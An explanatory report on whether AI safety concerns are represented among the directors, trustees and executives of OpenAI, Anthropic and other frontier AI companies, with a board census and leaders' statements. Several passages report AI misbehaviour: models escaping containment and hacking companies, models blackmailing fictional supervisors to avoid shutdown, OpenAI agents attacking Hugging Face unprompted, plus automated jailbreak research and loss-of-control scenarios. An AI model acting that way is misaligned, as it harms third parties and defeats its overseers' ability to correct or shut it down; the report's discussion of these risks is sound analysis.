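# Whether the AI Safety Community's Concerns Are Represented in the Leadership of Major AI Companies

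## The safety community, its concerns, and what it means to be represented

The AI safety community is the loose group of researchers, funders, organisations and writers who work on preventing catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It has no membership list and no single view. Its members have founded some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, sat on their boards, campaigned against them and resigned from them in protest. Whether the leadership of those companies represents the community's concerns became a public question in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. It came up again when OpenAI put the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on its nonprofit's board. Answering it requires knowing who the community is and what it fears, who makes decisions inside a company, and what it would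 take for anyone there to represent the community.

### Where the community came from

The AI safety community's earliest members were philosophers and essayists. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do, as a possible threat to humanity's survival. Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Readers of LessWrong, a web forum about clear reasoning, debated the threat well before most of the technology industry took it seriously. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* says that Greg Brockman reportedly organised a LessWrong reading group at the payments company Stripe before he co-founded OpenAI.

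In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* restated the philosophical worry as problems that machine learning researchers could work on. Its lead author was Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic. The paper set out five problems: avoiding harmful side effects; preventing "reward hacking", where a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its makers measure success; supervising systems whose work people cannot check in full; letting systems try new actions without disaster; and keeping systems reliable in conditions unlike their training data.

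Much of the safety community's money and many of its recruits came through effective altruism, a movement that formed about 15 years ago around the idea of giving money or time where they do the most good. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that the movement has no leader or spokesperson. Amodei, whom many consider a key early figure, now keeps his distance. The movement's main funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Another funder, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed in 2022 along with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange.

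*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, describes the AI safety community as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. The paper opens with an imagined student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus club, decides to spend a career on the risks of AI, and takes a job at a technology company building large language models. This route is common, and it explains why so many people who fear AI work for the companies that build it.

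### Strands and edges

Technical researchers make up the best-known strand. They work on alignment (getting a system to do what its makers intend), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model), evaluation, and control (limiting the damage that an untrustworthy system could do). People in AI governance work on laws, standards and the rules that companies set for themselves. Effective altruists and their foundations fund much of both kinds of work and steer people into jobs in these fields. Some groups, including MIRI and campaigners such as PauseAI, want companies to stop building more powerful systems altogether. One person can belong to several of these strands.

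People disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the simple view that it includes any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They find that this conflicts with how many people in the field use the term, which they associate with catastrophic risks from future systems. On the simple view, studying racial bias in hiring software is AI safety, but people who do this usually work under the label "AI ethics", and relations between the two groups are often poor. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes the safety movement as insular and objects that companies designed their published safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation or consulting the communities affected. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports the related criticism that the field is ideologically homogeneous, and adds that the field has since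 widened, for instance into technical work on governance.

Most people who ask about company boards have the narrower usage in mind. Its drawback is that a board could represent the AI safety community faithfully and still give most of the people AI affects no say.

### What the community fears

Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from the most capable AI systems. It has two main forms. The first is loss of control. Developers train these systems instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and training rewards behaviour that scores well, which does not guarantee that a system will pursue the intended goal in new situations. If such a system were far more capable than its overseers, they might be unable to correct it. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that superintelligent AI built with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". The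 second form is misuse, in which the system works as designed and somebody uses it to make a biological weapon or mount a large cyber attack.

Some of the evidence is no longer hypothetical. TVW's programme also covered reports of frontier models that broke out of containment during testing and hacked into real companies. Other reports describe models that tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid a shutdown, but these come from staged simulations and are weaker evidence of what a model would do in ordinary use. Neither kind of report shows that a catastrophe is likely, but both show that developers cannot yet count on their systems to stay within instructions.

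The worry extends well beyond the community. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Scott Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. Disempowerment includes futures in which everyone survives, so Scher overstates the same survey work in saying that the median researcher sees something like a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all". The answers are also opinions about an unprecedented event, which nobody has a track record of forecasting. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown and told TVW that centralised control of AI is the bigger danger.

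### Where the community disagrees with itself

The community agrees that the risk is serious but is deeply split over what to do about it. The physicist Max Tegmark (2025) sorts its members into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* One camp believes that superintelligence is coming regardless, so the more careful developers should build it first, while the other believes that nobody should race towards it. Leaders of both camps, including Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement about extinction risk in 2023. When Tegmark invited the chief executives of the American frontier companies to sign a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, none did.

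Two camps are probably too few. Replies to Tegmark distinguished people who never want superintelligence from people who want to wait until someone can build it safely, and others proposed adding a third group that backs both strategies because it doubts either will work. People who take the danger seriously also disagree about how to address it. An OpenAI employee objected that the 2025 statement was too vague to turn into law and that a ban would push development into secrecy, which he thought would be worse for safety.

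A sharper version of the dispute concerns people already inside the companies. Alexander coined the label "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA) for the view that worried firms should halt, and worried employees should quit, whatever their competitors do. He supports a negotiated global pause but thinks one probably won't happen, and that in a race without one it is better to have people who understand the danger inside the leading companies. He would therefore see a safety researcher who joins a company's leadership as an asset to the cause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to carry on, which would include that researcher.

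Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, argues that alignment researchers helped OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic advance the capabilities they feared. He recalls that colleagues at OpenAI justified WebGPT, a model that could browse the web, partly as a way to make models more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Ngo worked at OpenAI from 2021, so some of this is first-hand. The essay is openly partisan, though, and he says he is not confident that faster progress has been bad for the world. His narrower point, that people can be sincerely concerned about AI risk and still speed AI up, is hard to dismiss.

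The community also has smaller disagreements. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, complains that her peers worry far too much about over-regulation when under-regulation would do much more harm. The 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) said the movement's mistakes included supporting the leading AI companies and advocating a pause. Even Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to the community, draws criticism. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, a broadcast from the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin attacks it for circulating a draft federal bill under which a government order to stop training a dangerous model would lapse after 45 days.

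"The community's concerns" can mean concern about frontier risk or views on what policy should follow from it. The concern is widely shared, but people disagree about the policy, and no director could vote for all the policies proposed.

### Boards, chief executives and public benefit corporations

A company's board of directors oversees the business on behalf of its owners. It appoints and removes the chief executive, approves budgets and senior pay, and decides the largest questions, such as whether to sell the company. Shareholders normally elect the directors. Investors in young technology companies often bargain for board seats before they put money in (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*), and their special class of shares may also carry a veto over major corporate actions.

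A director has one vote among several, usually holds another job, and cannot individually give orders to staff. The chief executive runs the company full time, chooses the other executives, and controls most of what the board sees. One person can hold both positions, as Altman did before his dismissal. In most companies, management decides on product releases without a board vote. A director therefore has little say over any particular AI model unless a rule requires the board to make the decision.

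OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. A director who gives up a large profit for public safety can justify the choice by citing that purpose, whereas in an ordinary company she would have to argue that it eventually benefits shareholders. But the general statute does not require her to put the public purpose first. Enforcement is also weak, because only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue over the public purpose, and large shareholders seldom want less profit.

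Six companies matter most to this question. OpenAI and Anthropic are the most relevant because their founders gave safety as a reason for creating them and designed unusual structures around it. A nonprofit appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of Anthropic's, so the leadership of these two includes nonprofit directors and trustees as well as each company's own board and executives. Fan and Nguyen find that safety concerns also motivated the original structure of Elon Musk's xAI. Google and Meta train frontier models inside large listed companies whose boards were not designed with catastrophe in mind. Microsoft builds its own models and held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

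### Four senses of "represented"

In political theory, the usual starting point on representation is Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which distinguishes standing for a group from acting for it. A parliament with the same proportion of farmers as the country stands for farmers by resemblance. A lawyer who has never farmed may act for them, and may do it better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* calls these descriptive and substantive representation. It judges the first by how closely the representative resembles the group and the second by how well the outcomes serve it. People may therefore disagree about whether a group is represented without noticing that they are applying different tests.

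For AI companies it helps to split the idea four ways:

- Presence: people with a background in AI safety hold leadership positions. This is Pitkin's standing for a group by resemblance.
- Stated concern: leaders say publicly that they take frontier risk seriously, whatever their background.
- Formal power: a rule lets people charged with safety block, delay or change a decision, or replace those who make it.
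- Effect on decisions: the company acts differently from how it would have acted without those people. This comes closest to Pitkin's acting for a group.

Presence, stated concern, formal power and effect do not always occur together. Suppose a company lets an alignment researcher observe its board meetings. She reads the papers and may speak, but she has no vote. Tests suggest that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and she argues for a delay. The directors approve the release anyway, and that week the chief executive tells an interviewer that AI could be catastrophic. This company has presence and stated concern, but nobody responsible for safety has formal power, and the researcher had no effect on the decision.

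At a second company, a retired airline executive chairs a committee that must approve every release. He has never read an alignment paper and knows nobody in the community. He sees similar test results, thinks of an aircraft that has failed its inspection, and refuses to approve the release. The managers had planned to release the model that month, but they spend the next four months fixing it instead. The community has no presence in this case, yet it gets what it would have asked for.

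If the managers in the second case had already planned the delay, the refusal would have changed nothing, even though the minutes would read the same. Whether representation affects decisions depends on what would have happened without it. That makes this sense of representation the most important to anyone worried about a catastrophe, but also the hardest to establish from outside, since seats, speeches and bylaws are much easier to check.

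Unlike voters, who authorise a member of parliament and can throw her out, the AI safety community can neither elect nor dismiss a company's directors. A director with a safety background therefore has no mandate from the community, and strands of it other than her own may feel left out. That leaves a choice between what the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, calls selection and sanctions. Under selection, people look for a representative who already wants what they want and then largely trust her. Under sanctions, they assume her interests will differ from theirs, watch her closely and keep the means to punish or remove her. Putting safety researchers on boards relies on selection, while a power to replace directors is a sanction. Mansbridge thinks real arrangements always mix the two, and that selection works only where the representative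 has her own reasons for doing what the represented want. In an AI company, those reasons have to withstand pressure from investors, competition and concern for the value of her colleagues' shares.

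## The professional backgrounds of directors and trustees

Presence on a board is the easiest kind of representation to check, because companies announce new directors and describe their previous work. Twenty-two people sat on the boards of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and Anthropic or served as trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in early December 2026. Only three had worked on catastrophic AI risk before taking their seats. A looser definition that also includes national security officials and people who have overseen other dangerous technologies raises the number to nine.

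OpenAI and Anthropic both designed their governance with safety in mind, so their directors and trustees probably include more people from the safety community than those at other companies. The figures don't support any conclusion about the boards of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft or SpaceX, which owns xAI.

### Two rules for counting

Under the strict rule, a person counts if they had done research, policy or management work on preventing catastrophic harm from AI before taking the seat. Signing an open letter or running a company that builds AI is not enough. Sam Altman expressed concern by signing the 2023 extinction statement, but that does not qualify him under this rule.

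The broad rule includes everyone who passes the strict one, plus researchers who study how AI systems fail under attack, national security officials and advisers, and people who have been responsible for other technologies that can kill. The argument for it is that frontier risk includes cyber attacks and biological weapons, which many people outside the AI safety community have spent their careers on. For example, a board worried about a model that hacks might learn more from a former intelligence chief than from an alignment theorist.

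A generous coder can use the broad rule to make almost any distinguished board look safety-minded. When OpenAI (2024) announced three new directors, it credited all of them with experience of "complex regulatory environments", which most senior executives could claim. One of the three was Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. The broad rule therefore requires that the technology itself could do serious harm, and that controlling the harm was part of the person's job.

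| Person | Seat | Main background | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | OpenAI Foundation and Group | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | No | No |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI Foundation and Group | Chief executive of OpenAI | No | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | OpenAI Foundation and Group | Co-founder of the website Quora | No | No |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | OpenAI Foundation and Group | Physician; led drug development at Genentech, then the Gates Foundation | No | Yes |
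| Paul Nakasone | OpenAI Foundation and Group | Retired general; former director of the National Security Agency | No | Yes |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | OpenAI Foundation and Group | Infrastructure investor | No | No |
| Nicole Seligman | OpenAI Foundation and Group | Former general counsel of Sony | No | No |
| David Vélez | OpenAI Foundation and Group | Founder of the digital bank Nubank | No | No |
| Robin Vince | OpenAI Foundation and Group | Chief executive of the bank BNY | No | No |
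| Zico Kolter | OpenAI Foundation; observer at Group | Professor of machine learning | No | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI Foundation; observer at Group | Alignment researcher | Yes | Yes |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic board | AI researcher; chief executive of Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Daniela Amodei (chair) | Anthropic board | Former OpenAI manager; president of Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Yasmin Razavi | Anthropic board | Investor at Spark Capital | No | No |
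| Jay Kreps | Anthropic board | Co-founder of the software company Confluent | No | No |
| Reed Hastings | Anthropic board | Co-founder of Netflix | No | No |
| Chris Liddell | Anthropic board | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; White House aide | No | No |
| Vas Narasimhan | Anthropic board | Physician; chief executive of Novartis | No | Yes |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Anthropic's Trust | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | No | No |
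| Richard Fontaine | Anthropic's Trust | Head of a national security think tank | No | Yes |
| Ben Bernanke | Anthropic's Trust | Economist; former chair of the Federal Reserve | No | No |
| Christopher Stubbs | Anthropic's Trust | Astrophysicist; defence science adviser | No | Yes |

The totals differ a good deal from one body to the next:

| Body | Voting members | Strict rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
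| OpenAI Foundation board | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| OpenAI Group board | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Anthropic board | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Anthropic's Trust (one seat vacant) | 4 | 0 | 2 |

### OpenAI's two boards

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group have separate boards with mostly the same members. OpenAI's *Our structure* named eight Foundation directors as of June 2026. In July the Foundation appointed two bank chiefs, Vélez and Vince, to both boards, and in September Christiano joined the Foundation's board. With no known departures since June, the Foundation's board appears to have eleven directors.

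Christiano is the only one of the eleven who clearly passes the strict rule. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models to give answers that people rate highly. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. He later joined the US government body that tests frontier models, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He remains an adviser there but recuses himself from all model evaluations and from matters involving OpenAI.

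Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. According to the Foundation's own announcement, however, he is a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the models. Because Kolter, the other technical safety expert, is also only an observer there, none of that board's nine voting members had worked on catastrophic AI risk before joining.

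OpenAI planned at least part of this. When it restructured in October 2025, it announced that Kolter, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, would sit only on the Foundation's board, and that a second Foundation director would do the same within a year. Paul Christiano's arrival probably fills that second place. The arrangement can reasonably be defended on the grounds that whoever judges whether a model is safe to release should not also have to answer for the company's profits. The Foundation can also replace the Group's directors. Still, Christiano does not vote on the company's business, though someone who heard only that OpenAI had put him on its board would probably assume he does.

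The nine who do vote come mostly from business. Taylor and D'Angelo made their careers in software. OpenAI (2025) introduced Ogunlesi as a senior managing director at BlackRock and the founding partner of Global Infrastructure Partners, one of the largest infrastructure investors. The Foundation presented Vélez and Vince as people who had used technology to widen access to financial services, and said their experience would help OpenAI serve more businesses and people. These are good reasons to recruit a director, but they have little to do with frontier risk. The announcement for Christiano, by contrast, says that he takes seriously the possibility of catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and that the Foundation wants people who will challenge prevailing assumptions.

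### Anthropic's seven directors

Dario Amodei easily meets the strict rule, since he was lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* five years before Anthropic was founded. His sister Daniela, who has a degree in English literature, is not a researcher, but she also meets the rule because it counts management and she was vice-president of safety and policy at OpenAI. Business Today's *Anthropic eyes historic listing* attributes the siblings' departure from OpenAI in December 2020 to disputes over leadership and AI safety.

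Nobody else on Anthropic's board passes the strict test. Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart published by The Information, lists Yasmin Razavi under the venture capital firm Spark Capital and Jay Kreps as chief executive and co-founder of Confluent, which makes software for moving data between systems. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, co-founded Netflix. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, from November 2026, omits Kreps from its list of the board but does not report that he has left. If he has, the strict count becomes two of six.

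Chris Liddell joined in February 2026. Anthropic described him as a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper who served as deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term. Daniela Amodei praised his judgement where technology, public service and governance meet. He also ran a White House council on technology, but it worked on modernising the government's own computer systems, so he does not meet the broad rule either. A more lenient coder might count him because he sits on the board of a nuclear fusion company.

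Vas Narasimhan, a doctor who runs the drug company Novartis, followed in April. Anthropic noted that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in one of the most regulated industries. Daniela Amodei said he had spent years doing what Anthropic thinks about every day, getting powerful technology to people safely and at scale. That record qualifies him under the broad rule.

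Anthropic said that Narasimhan's appointment gave directors appointed by the Long-Term Benefit Trust a majority, which on a board of seven means at least four. Shah, the Trust's chair, has named Kreps and Hastings as its picks. The fourth is almost certainly Liddell, because the remaining three directors are two Anthropic founders and an investor. So the Trust, which Anthropic created to protect its public mission, has chosen two technology founders, a corporate finance chief and a pharmaceutical executive. The only directors with a background in AI safety are the two Anthropic founders, who would very likely be on the board even if the Trust had never existed.

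### Kolter, Nakasone and the drug developers

Kolter is the most borderline case under the strict rule, and he also chairs the committee that can halt an OpenAI release. When he joined in August 2024, OpenAI (2024) described his work as mainly about AI safety, alignment and robustness. His best-known early research was on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, for example by deciding whether a photograph shows a stop sign. An attacker can often change a classifier's answer by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. Kolter developed the first methods for training deep learning models that come with a mathematical proof that no alteration below a chosen size will change the answer. In 2023 his team showed that an automated search could find text that makes a language model bypass its safeguards.

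The 2023 work is a good reason to count him under the strict rule. If a model knows how to make a dangerous virus and only its training to refuse protects the public, a reliable way around the refusal is a catastrophic-risk problem. He is also chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup. But robustness also matters for driverless cars and spam filters, and a researcher can spend a career on it without thinking that AI might disempower humanity. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in presenting a new director as a safety expert, three months after it set up its safety committee. He seems to fit better under the broad rule, though someone who knows the field well could reasonably disagree. Counting him under the strict rule would raise the OpenAI Foundation's strict count from one to two and leave OpenAI Group's at zero.

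Paul Nakasone's background is easier to classify, but it is harder to judge whether it equips him to represent the AI safety community's concerns. He led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, so he knows a great deal about large cyber attacks. That expertise has become more relevant to OpenAI since he joined, given the recent break-ins by frontier models. But he spent his career defending against foreign governments and criminals, and nothing in that career required him to consider a system that might resist its makers.

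National security experience can also make directors and trustees less cautious, because an official trained to think about rival states may see a slowdown as the dangerous option. Dario Amodei welcomed Richard Fontaine, who also has a national security background, to Anthropic's Trust by saying in the company's announcement that keeping democratic nations in the lead in responsible AI development was essential to global security. Many people in the AI safety community agree with him, but those who want everyone to stop developing advanced AI would not see Fontaine's appointment, or Nakasone's, as a gain for their side.

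The two physicians with drug industry careers, Narasimhan and Desmond-Hellmann, pass the broad rule by an analogy between drugs and frontier models. A drug company has to test a product on volunteers in stages and convince a regulator that it is acceptably safe before selling it, and many people want something similar for frontier models. The analogy has limits. Narasimhan ran a company that needed approvals, so he does not have a regulator's experience of refusing them. Drug trials also measure harms that doctors know how to look for, whereas no test yet shows reliably that a model will stay under control. Without the two physicians, the broad count would fall from nine to seven, and Nakasone would be the only voting member of OpenAI Group's board who passes.

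Both rules exclude two people with long experience of rare disasters. Vince was chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, and Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. They dealt with dangers to banks and the economy, which are fairly different from those the AI safety community fears. Someone who thinks the main skill is spotting trouble early in a complicated system would probably include them both.

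### How the Trust's membership changed

Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees and lists AI safety first among the fields they should know. The original five were Christiano; Zach Robinson, now chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism; Kanika Bahl, who runs the global health charity Evidence Action; Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation that does a lot of defence work; and Shah, the only one who is still a trustee.

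The original Trust had one clear member of the AI safety field, the alignment researcher Christiano, and several people from the social circles around it. Most of them have since left. People often describe this change as establishment figures replacing safety experts, but that exaggerates how many safety experts there were. Matheny qualifies under the broad rule and perhaps under the strict one. Robinson had close ties to the AI safety community through effective altruism, but leading an effective altruist organisation is not the same as working on AI risk. Bahl and Shah came from global health.

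Fontaine was the first of the newcomers. He runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and had worked at the National Security Council, in the State Department and in Congress. Anthropic said it appointed him because AI and geopolitical risk increasingly overlap.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was the next to join the Trust, in January 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced in the same statement that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms. Cuéllar had been a justice of California's supreme court and was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Shah said that the Trust needed people who understood AI's role in competition between states. Cuéllar had also co-led California's working group on frontier AI models, which brings him closer to meeting the strict rule than any other newcomer. In August he left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief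 global affairs officer.

Bernanke's appointment in July had an economic rationale. Anthropic (2026) quoted Daniela Amodei as saying that AI may have larger economic effects than any technology in modern history, and that his judgement would help the company anticipate how AI will affect workforces. Bernanke said that the range of possible outcomes was enormous and would depend partly on the institutions people build around the technology.

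Christopher Stubbs, the newest trustee, helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he was also Harvard's dean of science and belongs to JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. He meets the broad rule because of his JASON membership. Daniela Amodei praised his record of following evidence against the prevailing wisdom of his field, and Shah cited his experience of running large scientific projects. Stubbs has also written about AI, but on the narrower problem of making AI-assisted research reproducible when a model can give different answers to the same question.

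Zvi Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's prospectus closely when it came out in the autumn, concluded that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This is hard to dispute as a description of its membership. The prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), says the company intends the trustees to have expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The current four cover the last three fields well, but none of them had worked on AI safety in the sense the community uses.

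Anthropic says the Trust's composition reflects the range of areas AI will affect beyond technology and business, including global health, international security and democratic institutions. Other arguments for this composition are that the company already employs many safety researchers, and that trustees whose main job is choosing directors need to be good judges of people. An alignment researcher might also know Anthropic's staff too well to oversee them comfortably.

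The weak point in that answer is that the trustees rely on the company. If Anthropic's managers assure them that a new model is safe, a former central banker and an astrophysicist can ask sensible questions, but they will struggle to judge whether a confident answer is correct. They could hire outside experts, which would help if they knew when to consult them. A trustee who could understand the technical evidence unaided would make the other four more independent, and one seat is vacant. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, so four people from outside the field will decide whether to appoint someone who works in it.

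Turnover is also part of the explanation. Few people understand frontier AI and have no financial ties to it, and other institutions want to recruit them. Christiano left for the US government and has since joined the board of a competitor's nonprofit parent, while Cuéllar left to join Anthropic itself.

### Executives, beliefs and money

Counting board seats understates how many of Anthropic's leaders come from AI safety. Only two of the company's seven co-founders, all of whom left OpenAI, are directors. Of the others, Christopher Olah leads its research into how models work internally, and Jared Kaplan is chief science officer. Both are more involved in how Anthropic trains its models than most outside directors are. Counting seats also gives Dario Amodei, the chief executive, the same weight as any outside director.

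A director's biography is weak evidence of what the director believes. Bernanke may worry about loss of control, but nothing in his career would show it. Nor does a safety background show which side a director takes in the safety community's own disputes. The companies also supply the biographies and choose what to include. OpenAI stressed safety when it introduced Kolter, and Anthropic stressed medicine when it introduced Narasimhan. A director who had quietly funded alignment research for ten years would fail the strict rule if nobody mentioned it.

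The census also doesn't cover financial interests. Trustees hold no stake in Anthropic, but the directors they appoint may. A Financial Express report on insiders' holdings says that a company owned by Narasimhan and his wife bought just under $10 million of Anthropic's shares. According to another Financial Express report, a charitable fund that Hastings set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more in the public offering. The founders have the largest personal stakes. Dario and Daniela Amodei each held around 240 million shares before the offering, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. They are the only two directors who pass the strict rule, and they have far more money to lose from a long delay than anyone else on the board. The four trustees have no money at stake in a delay, but none of them comes from AI safety.

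## What chief executives and founders say about catastrophic risk

A director's career only hints at what she believes, so her public statements are a more direct test. Most of the people who run frontier AI companies say that AI could cause a catastrophe, but that can cover three separate claims:

- the risk is real;
- reducing it matters more than the company's commercial goals;
- the company would bear a cost alone to reduce it, even if its competitors did nothing.

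Most leaders say catastrophic risk from AI is real. Several say it takes priority over profit, but usually in terms too general to check. Few promise to make sacrifices unless their competitors do too, and the delays they have announced so far are weeks or months long.

### Founders who worried early

Several founders feared AI before they had a product to sell. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, told LessWrong in a 2011 interview that he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. DeepMind nevertheless aimed to "solve intelligence". When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders negotiated an ethics board as part of the deal.

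Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, compared building AI to summoning a demon in 2014 and gave $10 million to safety research soon afterwards. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December, he and Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit whose stated aim was to benefit humanity without having to make money. Musk has said that he also wanted a counterweight to Google.

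Anthropic's co-founders told Vox in 2023 that they left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first (*The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he entered AI in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research. By 2016 he was working on the risks of AI and questioning whether to be in the field at all. He decided that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so a careful company could lower it for everyone by setting an example that others had to match.

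This history is good evidence that the concern was sincere, at least at the start. But fear of AI in someone else's hands can also be a reason to build it faster, and worried people have founded one competitor after another. Musk helped start OpenAI partly because he distrusted Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Musk founded xAI after falling out with OpenAI.

### Who signed in 2023

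The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk in May 2023. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it, as did Legg, Suleyman, OpenAI's then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The OpenAI director Adam D'Angelo also signed, although he has no background in AI safety.

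The chief executives of Google, Microsoft and Meta did not sign. Musk was not on the list when it came out either, but two months earlier he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He announced xAI that July.

Signing the statement is reasonable evidence that someone thinks the risk is real, because the text explicitly mentions "extinction". Signatories did not commit to any action, so an executive could sign it and still approve new models. A missing signature is weak evidence of indifference, since Musk did not sign but had been more outspoken about the danger than most of the people who did.

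### What leaders said in 2026

By 2026 several leaders were explaining their views at much greater length. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* had reported in September 2025 that Amodei saw a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which he said could mean destabilised societies, severe misuse or a threat to human existence.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (January 2026) wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it. He also criticised "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that this criticism caricatured people more worried than Amodei and discouraged anyone from speaking plainly or proposing action that would require sacrifices. Amodei therefore shares the safety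 community's central fear but openly disagrees with those in it who want to stop AI development.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. This was partly because he thought recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. His other reason was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

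Amodei, who now favours slowing down, writes that it made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning later ones. He thinks current models are capable enough to make the extra time useful.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published a similar warning six days before Amodei's. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he called for "extreme caution" and favoured a mix of continued development and coordinated slowdowns. According to *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI pede 'cautela extrema' com avanço acelerado da IA* (Exame, 2026), he feared that nobody was prepared for a rapid and continuing rise in machine intelligence. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on shared safety limits. He also conceded that no laboratory,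 including his own, had satisfactorily solved the safety problems he thought companies should have to solve before building larger models.

The chief scientist made this admission only days after the company released its most advanced model. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also describing how much AI had sped up its research. The company said its agents now did three days' work for every day its human researchers worked.

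Altman replied to Amodei that he agreed about pacing and said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis also expressed support.

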